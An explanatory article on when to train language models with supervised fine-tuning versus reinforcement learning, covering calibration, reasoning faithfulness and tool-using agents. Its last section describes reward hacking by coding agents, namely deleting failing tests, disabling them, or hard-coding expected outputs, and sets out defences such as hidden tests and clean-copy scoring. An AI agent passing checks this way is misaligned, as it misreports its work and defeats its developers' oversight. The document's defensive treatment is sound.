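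Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one of these weightings. If the model is flexible enough to get every example right, they all have the same optimum. But training usually stops before reaching it, and the weighting then determines which examples the model still gets wrong. Heavy weight on improbable labels isn't always good, because some of the labels at 1% will be mistakes by the staff, and SFT gives those the most weight.

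### Accuracy can spoil the probabilities

A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives 70%, about 70% turn out to have that label. Suppose that 70% of messages with a certain wording are refund requests and 30% are complaints, and nothing in the text tells them apart. With $p$ now standing for the probability of "refund", SFT maximises

$$0.7 \ln p + 0.3 \ln (1-p),$$

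which peaks at $p$ = 0.7. RL maximises expected accuracy,

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

which peaks at $p$ = 1. If the model samples its labels, RL raises accuracy from 58% to 70%. But the SFT model also scores 70% if it always picks its most probable label, and it still reports how uncertain it is.

That information is useful when some mistakes cost more than others. If missing a fraudulent payment costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the company should flag every payment with a fraud probability above 1 in 51, or about 2%. It can't apply that rule with a model that outputs only 0% or 100%. SFT models can also become overconfident when they overfit, but adjusting the temperature on held-out data often corrects this.

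Another approach has the model state a probability and rewards it with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The expected reward is highest when the model states the true probability, but *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that the RL algorithm can still lead the model away from it. In the first test, a minimal model output one token, a probability from 0.01 to 0.99, for each of 10,000 questions in 20 categories with different true rates. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in real CRISPR experiments, and was tested on disrupted genes that were absent from training. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, after sorting the predictions into ten bins.

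| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulated | Accuracy, simulated | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, GRPO drove every prediction to 0.01 or 0.99. Accuracy hardly differs, so a team that tracked only accuracy would miss the problem.

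For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and half the answers in a group are 70% while the other half are 90%. If the event happens, the 90% guess scores better by ln(0.9/0.7), or 0.25. If it doesn't, the 90% guess scores worse by ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10. The 70% guess scores better on average, because 0.3 × 1.10 is more than 0.7 × 0.25. But GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so the better guess gets an advantage of +1 and the worse guess gets −1, whether or not the event happens. The 90% guess therefore gets an advantage of +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%, and training moves towards it.

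Khatri and colleagues found that the method of normalising advantages made little difference in mathematics, so a setting that is harmless there can ruin a model trained to forecast. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to state how likely they are to succeed. It adds a reward for confidence near 50% to stop the stated confidence from collapsing to 0% or 100%. With this added term, the confidence is worse at ranking likely successes above likely failures. The term also rewards a model for understating a justified confidence of 99%.

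### Where RL still has a use

The argument for SFT depends on knowing the right label. Suppose the company instead wants to send each message to one of five teams, and its records show only whether the team that received a message solved the problem, not whether the other four would have. RL can learn from this because it needs a score only for the choice the model made. If a program can score all five choices, sampling is again unnecessary. The developer can compute the expected reward exactly by summing each choice's probability times its score, then differentiate it.

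RL can also optimise a metric that has no useful gradient, such as F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases that the model finds. F1 depends on a whole set of predictions and changes in jumps. Training with SFT and then choosing the probability threshold that gives the best F1 on held-out data is simpler and worth trying first.

SFT can train a model to forecast, even though nobody can score a forecast until after the event. The outcome then serves as a label, which SFT can use to train the model to give "yes" or "no" the right probability. Bereket and Leskovec's main comparison covers only RL algorithms, so it shows that RL can produce calibrated forecasts of experiments, but not whether RL forecasts better than SFT on the same outcomes.

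The strongest reason to use RL is that the model may do better if it reasons before giving the label. With $z$ for the reasoning, the probability of the right label becomes

$$p = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z).$$

The task now has many steps. The user may see only one token, but the model first chooses perhaps 200 others, and each affects what follows. The label is a target for the last token only, and nobody has written down the right reasoning. The sum also runs over every possible $z$, so the developer can't compute $p$ from a single pass through the model.

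The earlier relation still holds in a different form. Davis and Recht show that

$$\nabla \log p = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z, y^* \mid x) \,\big|\, \text{the label is right}\big],$$

which is the average SFT gradient over the model's own successful answers. Plain RL again follows this gradient multiplied by $p$. The difference is that both methods now have to sample, so SFT loses its main advantage unless someone supplies good reasoning to imitate.

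Sampling works less well for labels than for mathematics, because the model often gives the same label every time. If it gives one label 95% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 answers will contain only that label and give no training signal. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) reports this problem with GRPO on text classification. The paper balances the labels by repeating examples of rare ones, then drops groups whose answers all agree. With both steps, training reached its peak three to five times faster than with balancing alone. On one medical dataset, dropping groups without balancing made training collapse.

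### Comparisons on labelled text

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GTA*, compared SFT with GRPO on four classification datasets. GRPO sampled 16 answers per text. They also tested their own method, in which the model writes a guess, some reasoning and a final answer. It learns the guess from the label with the SFT loss, and the reasoning and final answer through RL. These are the accuracies for two of their three models:

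| Dataset and model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, 5 grades, Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 61.7% | 59.3% | 62.0% |
| Voice commands, 18 topics, Qwen3-4B | 69.0% | 92.6% | 90.6% | 92.9% |
| Tweets, 6 emotions, Qwen3-4B | 51.2% | 92.2% | 84.6% | 93.0% |
| News, 5 topics, Qwen3-4B | 80.4% | 97.7% | 94.9% | 97.9% |
| Film reviews, Llama-3.2-3B | 38.4% | 59.9% | 56.3% | 61.2% |
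| Voice commands, Llama-3.2-3B | 19.6% | 91.7% | 84.1% | 92.8% |
| Tweets, Llama-3.2-3B | 41.7% | 93.0% | 74.4% | 93.3% |
| News, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.3% | 97.4% | 91.3% | 97.5% |

SFT was more accurate than GRPO in all 12 pairings of model and dataset, including the four with Qwen2.5-3B. The combined method beat SFT in all 12, but only by 0.1 to 1.3 points. On the news set, which has 1,000 test articles, 0.1 points is one article. The consistent lead suggests a real gain, but a small one for a method that writes reasoning for every text.

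Most of the combined method's benefit came from the labels. When Zeng and colleagues trained the guess with RL as well, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on film reviews fell from 61.6% to 57.4%, slightly below its accuracy with ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO still fell short of the combined method after about ten passes through the data.

Before any training, switching on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode raised its accuracy on tweets from 51.2% to 58.0% and on news from 80.4% to 90.0%. SFT still raised accuracy on tweets far more, perhaps because the task depends on how the dataset's makers used words such as "love" and "joy". A model can learn such conventions from labels but can't work them out by reasoning.

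SFT and reinforcement learning can also complement each other. *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026) first trained small models with SFT to label diseases in radiology reports, then applied GRPO with rewards for the right diseases and format. GRPO improved accuracy further without any examples of reasoning. SFT on the labels followed by SFT on a small set of reasoning examples also improved accuracy and produced stronger reasoning.

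Evidence on multiple choice is less direct because Cheng and colleagues' GPQA-Diamond results come from models trained on mathematics, so they measure transfer. Training on multiple-choice questions also rewards lucky guesses. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions, always reaching the right option, and guesses among four options on the rest. It answers 55% of the questions correctly, and 27% of its rewarded answers are guesses. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends adding more classes or asking for short written answers instead.

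### Does the reasoning affect the answer?

A model can learn to write reasoning that makes no difference to its label, because the reward depends only on the label. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this in April 2026. They cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had originally given. The causal importance of the reasoning is

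$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. A score near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason. A second measure, sufficiency, asks whether another model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it also has the question.

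Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RL on 40 puzzle-like tasks with short answers that a program can check. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1.

They then trained a second set of models in the same way, but made them answer directly, without reasoning first. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the reasoning models scored about 5 points lower on average than the direct ones. Where either measure had ended high, the reasoning models scored 18 points higher. On some tasks, such as transforming a matrix, the reasoning deteriorated into vague plans, while on geometry problems the models wrote out calculations and used them.

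Both sets of models were trained with RL. For the direct models, SFT on the known answers would have been the natural alternative, and according to the derivation above, SFT should learn faster than RL from hard examples. The tasks are further from everyday classification than Zeng and colleagues' datasets.

Reasoning may help with a task even when its importance is low, since the model may not have found useful reasoning yet. On eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. Without this step, accuracy levelled off at about 30% during RL. With larger sets of examples, up to 512, final accuracy was between about 50% and 63%, and the model relied on its reasoning far more. Directly rewarding either measure also made the reasoning more important but did not raise accuracy.

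### A checklist for short answers

1. Have two experts label the same hundred cases. OpenAI advises against RL when careful people often disagree about the answer. SFT can still learn from such cases if the training set keeps both experts' labels, because the split teaches the model how uncertain to be.

2. If right labels exist, train with SFT first. Choose the label or threshold from the model's probabilities, according to what each kind of mistake costs.

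3. Test whether reasoning helps by comparing the starting model's accuracy with and without it. Then cut the reasoning short and see whether the answers change. If neither makes a difference, stay with SFT, which also avoids generating hundreds of tokens for every message.

4. If reasoning helps and labels exist, use both methods. Start with SFT on the labels or on a few dozen worked examples, then apply RL to a set with balanced labels.

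5. If there is a score but no label, use RL, provided that the model already succeeds some of the time. When a program can score every option, compute the expected reward exactly instead of sampling.

6. If users need a probability, reward the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, turn off GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and measure calibration on held-out cases. For a product that needs both a probability and an explanation, *CLSGen* (2026) describes a model with a separate output for each, trained without RL.

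7. Judge the RL model against an SFT model trained on the same labels. The untrained model is too weak a baseline, since in Zeng and colleagues' tests GRPO beat it every time and still lost to SFT.

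## Using reinforcement learning for long tasks with tools

A model can classify a support message with one label, but fixing the fault the message describes may take fifty actions, and the result is unknown until the end. An agent is a model that uses tools to do this kind of work, and the scaffold is the program that runs the model's commands and returns their output.

An agent might be asked to fix a calendar program that crashes when a yearly event starts on 29 February. It receives the bug report and a copy of the code. It searches the files for "yearly", opens the function that works out the next date, and finds that the function only adds one to the year. It writes a short script that reproduces the crash. Its first edit moves the event to 28 February in non-leap years. This stops the crash, but a test still fails because the event stays on 28 February in the next leap year. The agent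 reads the error message, changes the function to count from the original start date, runs the tests again and submits the fix.

The widely used benchmark SWE-bench consists of real repairs like this one. According to *SERA* (2026), a task counts as solved if the tests that used to fail now pass and no test that used to pass breaks. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of 500 Python tasks from 12 projects. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a typical training set-up, in which the model attempts about 280 such tasks in a sandbox with no internet access and gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

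Each command changes what the agent sees next, and the agent learns what a file contains only by opening it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats this as the main difference from ordinary RL on language models, where the model effectively makes a single decision. The policy gradient still works, as long as the loss excludes the tools' output.

### Leaving the teacher's path

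Suppose an expert demonstrates the leap-year edit and gets it right the first time. The demonstration contains no failing test, so a model trained on it never practises reading the resulting error message. If the model makes the 28 February mistake, it ends up in a situation the demonstration didn't cover, and it may then make worse mistakes.

Ross and Bagnell worked out how much this can cost in 2010. Let a task have $T$ steps, and let the copied policy choose wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. Count each wrong step as a cost of 1. If the policy never gets back on track, a first mistake at step $t$ spoils all the remaining steps, so the expected cost is about

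$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon T(T+1)}{2}.$$

The general bound is $\varepsilon T^2$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare it with a bound of $u\varepsilon T$ for a policy whose error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches itself. Here $u$ is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert then takes over. With an error rate of 0.2% and $u$ = 1, the bounds are:

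| Policy | Bound | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only on the expert's states | $\varepsilon T^2$ | 5 | 20 |
| Trained on its own states, with cheap recovery | $\varepsilon T$ | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In DAgger, their method for getting the second bound, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the answers collected so far. On-policy distillation does much the same with a stronger model as the expert. RL also trains on the learner's own states, but it needs only a score for the result.

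The 5 in the table applies when every wrong step adds its own penalty, but a repair either passes or fails. If the expert's method always works, a copy with a 0.2% error rate per step completes about 90% of fifty-step repairs without a mistake, so it fails at most 10% of them. Recovering from mistakes matters much more at an error rate of 2%, where 64% of attempts contain at least one.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, go further and show that long tasks need not require more demonstrations. They study imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. With $n$ demonstrations, a total reward of at most $R$, and a set $\Pi$ of policies that the learner could represent, the shortfall from a deterministic expert is at most of order

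$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}.$$

The formula does not include the number of steps. Policies learned by imitation for a walking robot and an Atari game did no worse on longer tasks, as the formula predicts. Foster and colleagues also prove that consulting the expert during training can't improve on this without further assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had reached a similar worst-case result.

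The theorem assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. A small model copying a much larger one may not satisfy the first assumption. But a task's length alone doesn't make demonstrations inadequate, so the case for using RL on long tasks has to rest on experiments.

### Fifty actions, one reward

RL trains on the states the agent itself reaches, but it gets very little information about what to do in them. GRPO gives every action in a successful repair the same credit, including a wrong first edit that the agent later corrected. Working out which actions contributed to the success is called credit assignment.

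Averaging over many attempts solves the problem in principle. If repairs succeed 40% of the time after one opening move and 20% after another, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 40 attempts with each move. If the success rates are 32% and 30%, that takes over 4,000 attempts with each. Many of the fifty actions in a repair probably change the success rate by no more than two percentage points, and each attempt requires running real commands and tests.

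Early in training, a group of attempts may contain no successes to average. *PivotRL* (2026), a study by researchers at NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Before training, the model solved 5.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and 2.5% of those in BrowseComp, which tests web browsing. If all tasks in each benchmark were equally hard, 64% of groups of eight attempts on Terminal-Bench and 82% on BrowseComp would contain no success. The actual shares would be higher because tasks vary in difficulty.

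Developers can make success more likely by starting an attempt partway through a demonstration, so that fewer steps remain. They can also score each turn (one complete message or command from the model) without waiting for the final result, or use SFT to raise the success rate before RL begins.

### Scoring one turn at a time

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, cut tool-use conversations into single turns and gave partial credit for each call. The reward is

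$$R = R_{\text{format}} + 6 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points possible}} - 3,$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise. Suppose the right call searches for "yearly" in the folder "src", and the model searches for "yearly" in "tests". It earns one point for the tool, one for the parameter names, and one of two for the values. That is three points out of four, so the reward is 1 + 4.5 − 3 = 2.5 out of a possible 4. An all-or-nothing reward would give zero.

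They trained on 4,000 examples and tested on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which covers single calls, several calls at once, and conversations that need calls over many turns:

| Model | Before training | SFT on all 4,000 | SFT on 400, then GRPO | GRPO alone | GRPO alone, multi-turn tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4% | 40.7% | 40.9% | 46.2% | 2.3% |
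| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% | 42.0% | 46.4% | 53.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 58.4% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 44.2% | 42.5% | 44.1% | 1.4% |

RL clearly beat SFT on the Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. These models are now old, and the last column shows that the result provides little evidence about long tasks. Computing the reward also required knowing the correct tool call at every turn, so the examples supplied far more information than a test of the final result would.

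The 7B model also answered multi-step search questions, a task it had not trained on. RL raised its accuracy only from 69.6% to 72.0%, while SFT lowered it to 30.4%, so most of RL's lead over SFT came from SFT's drop. Adding a reward for longer reasoning lowered the 1.5B model's BFCL score from 46.2% to 33.2%. *MATCH* (2026) reviews later reward designs, including penalties for unnecessary tool calls and partial credit that gets stricter during training.

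*PivotRL* applies turn-level training to much longer tasks. At each turn of an expert demonstration, the starting model proposes several next actions, and a checker marks each as acceptable or not. The method keeps only turns where some proposals pass and others fail, except those where most pass, and then trains on the remaining turns with GRPO. The filter matters because 71% of randomly chosen turns gave no learning signal.

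The checker accepts any action that would work, such as a differently worded search for the same function. On τ²-Bench, a test of conversations that require tools, rewarding only exact copies of the expert's action gave 57.3%, slightly below SFT's 58.4%. Accepting equivalent actions raised this to 59.7%, and adding the filter raised it to 63.8%.

The study trained a separate model for each of four kinds of task, using the same demonstrations for SFT and RL:

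| Benchmark | Before training | SFT | *PivotRL* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-Bench (conversations with tools) | 44.4% | 58.4% | 63.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 19.1% | 37.4% | 32.7% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 5.4% | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| BrowseComp (web browsing) | 2.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

RL did better than SFT on three of the four, but worse on software repair. One possible reason is that *PivotRL* always starts from the expert's history. The model chooses its own next action but never has to continue after its own earlier mistakes, which is the practice that, according to the imitation-learning argument, it needs. Nobody has tested this explanation. Full-length RL does provide that practice, but on SWE-bench it took about four times as many turns and 5.5 times as long as *PivotRL* to reach the same accuracy.

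On eight tests of other abilities, SFT lowered scores by 9.8 points on average, while *PivotRL* left them almost unchanged (+0.2). Most of SFT's losses came from the command-line model, whose score on AIME 2025 fell from 86.0% to 21.6%. SFT on agent demonstrations therefore carries a serious risk of forgetting, but the amount depends heavily on which demonstrations a team uses.

Developers can also use a learned score as the reward instead of test results. *SWE-RM* (2025) reports that RL was faster and more stable with the learned score, and that first-attempt accuracy was 3 points higher. A graded score can rank attempts that all fail the tests, which may explain the gain.

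### Before and after the RL stage

Developers usually run SFT on demonstrations first, so the most direct evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after its RL stage. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports such pairs for two repair agents, and *PivotRL* does so for Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model:

| Model and benchmark | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
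| SWE-Master 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| SWE-Master 32B, SWE-bench Verified | 57.8% | 61.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, SWE-bench Verified | 12.9% | 61.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, τ²-Bench | 48.0% | 64.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, Terminal-Bench | 23.3% | 34.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, BrowseComp | 13.0% | 25.0% |

The two largest models finish with nearly the same score on SWE-bench Verified, but RL appears to add 48 points to Nemotron and fewer than 4 to the other, mostly because Nemotron started much lower. After SFT, Nemotron scored less than half as high as the smallest model in the table, which has only 4 billion parameters, so it probably had ability that its SFT checkpoint didn't show on this task. Its RL stage also included other training environments for reasoning, chat and agent work, so the gain can't be credited to *PivotRL* alone.

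The 32B SWE-Master agent's 3.6-point gain is 18 more repairs out of 500, too few to reliably distinguish from chance with a single pair of scores. Better demonstrations may raise the score by more. *SWE-Master* lists three other agents that started from the same 32B model, used the same scaffold and had only SFT. They scored 20.6%, 38.0% and 57.6%.

### When RL alone collapses

Long tool tasks can also go badly wrong in a way that short answers rarely do. In *ToolRL*, RL alone beat RL after SFT for every model. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, found nearly the reverse when a model had to complete a whole conversation, with every tool call right, before it earned a positive reward. They trained two small Qwen models on 300 BFCL questions and tested them on the multi-turn part of the benchmark:

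| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| GRPO alone | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| SFT alone | 16.8% | 20.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on solutions to failed questions | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| The same, plus SFT on written reflections | 25.8% | 19.5% |

The failures began when RL made a few control tokens too probable. These tokens mark where a tool call starts or a turn ends, so that the scaffold can process the output. They began to appear in the wrong places, first as stray fragments inside ordinary replies. Eventually, the 1.5B model mostly opened a tool call and ended its turn without writing anything in between. A scaffold can't run an empty call, so every task failed.

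Hao and colleagues argue that the ability to use tools was still there. They tested the 1.5B model on a second benchmark, ACEBench, once in the format it had trained on and once in a new one:

| Training | New tools, familiar format | New tools, new format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO alone | 0.0% | 24.8% |
| SFT alone | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on solutions | 21.6% | 8.8% |
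| The same, plus reflections | 25.8% | 12.0% |

The model that had collapsed completely in the familiar format worked almost normally in the new one, so the damage was mostly limited to the familiar format. But in the new format it did no better than the untrained model, and both scored zero on multi-turn tasks. The result shows that a simple ability survived RL, but not that RL had taught the model anything about long tasks.

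Alternating RL with SFT gave the best scores on BFCL, but every trained version did worse than the untrained model on new tools, in both formats. A team that expects its tools to change should test on new tools and new call formats before adopting this alternating approach.

These were very small models with little training data, so collapse may be less common in larger ones. It is easy to watch for, because measuring the share of malformed or empty calls takes almost no compute, and in these runs stray markers appeared before the complete collapse. For Qwen3-1.7B, SFT followed by GRPO did better than direct RL for a while and then fell to zero, so an earlier checkpoint would have been worth keeping.

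### Coverage of a search agent

Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with RL-trained models when given enough attempts, but the tasks they tested didn't involve tools. An agent with tools can use the result of one search to decide on the next, which no number of separate single-search attempts can replace. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures pass@$(k,T)$, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts of up to $T$ rounds of tool use each.

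They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, using either SFT on expert searches or GRPO with a reward for the right answer. The agent could search ten paragraphs per question. One kind of question needs two independent searches. Another needs the first result to phrase the second search, as in asking for the nationality of a film's director. These are the numbers of problems solved within 64 attempts, out of 100 of each kind:

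| Problems | Before training | SFT | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, no tool and no training | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the starting model scored 36.3% with a single attempt and the RL model scored 33.5%. The RL model overtook it at around four attempts and its lead grew with more attempts, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL gave the agent new capabilities.

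That conclusion rests on very few problems. RL gained five and lost one, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. The comparison with SFT is stronger, since RL solved nine problems that SFT missed and missed only one that SFT solved ($p \approx 0.02$). RL also lowered accuracy on single attempts, which is strange for a method that rewards right answers. With only 200 training questions, the model may have learned habits that didn't carry over to the test. A version with a bonus for unusual searches did no better, gaining four problems and losing three.

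Zhai and colleagues' analysis suggests sharpening. Both the starting model and the RL model stopped benefiting from extra rounds after two, so RL hadn't taught the agent to make use of longer sequences of searches. They describe RL as shifting probability among strategies the model already had, towards those that lead to right answers. SFT, by contrast, made the searches less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the SFT model tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 before training and 45 after RL.

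Many agents should be judged on reliability rather than coverage. An agent that changes a customer's files, for example, has to work every time. The RLHF Book's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents* describes a stricter score, pass^k, which counts a task only if all $k$ attempts succeed. If attempts are independent, an agent with 90% accuracy succeeds eight times in a row 43% of the time, and one with 95% accuracy does so 66% of the time. RL can therefore raise this score substantially even if it only makes an agent more reliable.

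### The tool, the scaffold and the training

Tools can extend what a model can do without any training. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove this with a problem whose solution includes the output of a random function. If the output has $m$ bits, a model without access to the function can only guess it, so

$$P_{\text{text}}(\text{solution}) = 2^{-m}\, P_{\text{tool}}(\text{solution}).$$

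At 20 bits, the model without the tool is about a million times less likely to write the solution. The second argument, which is more relevant to everyday work, is that a program to check ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while a model checking them one by one in text would exceed its token limit.

Lin and Xu also report that a tool-using model beat its text-only counterpart on pass@k in mathematics, including on problems that need more insight than calculation. But the proof is about the tool, so it also applies to a model that has had no RL. Comparing an RL-trained agent that has a code interpreter with a base model that doesn't would attribute gains from the interpreter to RL.

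*ToolVision* (2026) trains models to use visual tools. Before RL begins, it runs the same questions with and without tools to measure how much the tools help. Its reward then favours tool calls only on questions where they helped. The paper also takes the view that RL in practice mainly refines abilities that SFT has made possible.

The scaffold also affects performance. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes scaffolds that summarise earlier steps when a task gets long, shorten long error messages, or give the agent a memory it can consult later. Any of these could turn a failed repair into a successful one with the same model, and so can more turns and longer reasoning.

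Suppose a repair agent improves from 10% to 45% over a year. A team could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time (the numbers are invented):

| Model and set-up | Tasks solved | Points added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model, no tools | 10% | |
| With a command line | 22% | 12 |
| With a better scaffold | 30% | 8 |
| With 100 turns instead of 50 | 34% | 4 |
| After RL, everything else the same | 45% | 11 |

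Here RL accounts for 11 of the 35 points. This split depends on the order of the steps, since RL may teach the model to make better use of the scaffold or the extra turns. Running the RL model in the old set-up as well would show how much the gains from RL and the new set-up depend on each other.

Public measurements rarely separate the effect of RL from that of other changes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that each new model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. These estimates have risen quickly as developers have used more RL, but successive models also differ in pretraining, SFT data and how much they reason before acting. Small improvements from any of these can have a large effect on long tasks. If an agent can't recover from mistakes, raising its success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles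 the length of task it completes half the time, from about 69 steps to 138. Isolating RL's effect would require testing checkpoints from before and after RL with the same scaffold and limits.

### Passing the tests without fixing the bug

An agent can earn the reward for fixing a bug without fixing it. It might delete the failing test, change the settings so the test never runs, or make the function return the expected output only for the input that the test uses. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. Long tasks offer more opportunities for reward hacking than short answers do, because the agent can often change the files that determine its score.

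RL can spread such a trick quickly. If seven honest attempts at a hard repair fail and the eighth passes by cheating, GRPO strongly reinforces every action in the eighth. *What Broke & Why* warns that an agent free to run any command will try dangerous ones, and recommends a filter to stop the agent from sabotaging the tests. But a filter blocks only the tricks its designer thought of, so it shouldn't be the only protection.

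A safer design applies the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project and runs the original tests there, instead of scoring the agent's own workspace. This prevents the agent from passing by deleting tests or altering settings, but it doesn't catch a function written to satisfy one known input. To catch that, the team needs a second set of tests, with different inputs, that the agent never sees. If the pass rate keeps rising on the visible tests but stays flat on the hidden ones, the agent is probably learning to pass the visible tests rather than to solve the task.

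The checker needs testing before training starts. An agent should earn no reward for doing nothing, or on any task that has no honest solution, such as a bug report paired with a test that requires the opposite behaviour. Mixing a few dozen of these unsolvable tasks into each evaluation will reveal many kinds of cheating, including some that nobody predicted.

People should also read the transcripts of successful attempts, starting with those from just after a sudden jump in reward and those that are suspiciously short. Hidden tests can reject a legitimate fix that works in an unexpected way, so failing them doesn't prove cheating, but it is a reason to read the transcript.

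At least one useful check should stay out of the reward, so that it can still reveal what the others miss. Once a check affects the reward, for example as a penalty, training pushes the agent to satisfy it, whether by behaving honestly or by cheating in a way the check doesn't detect.
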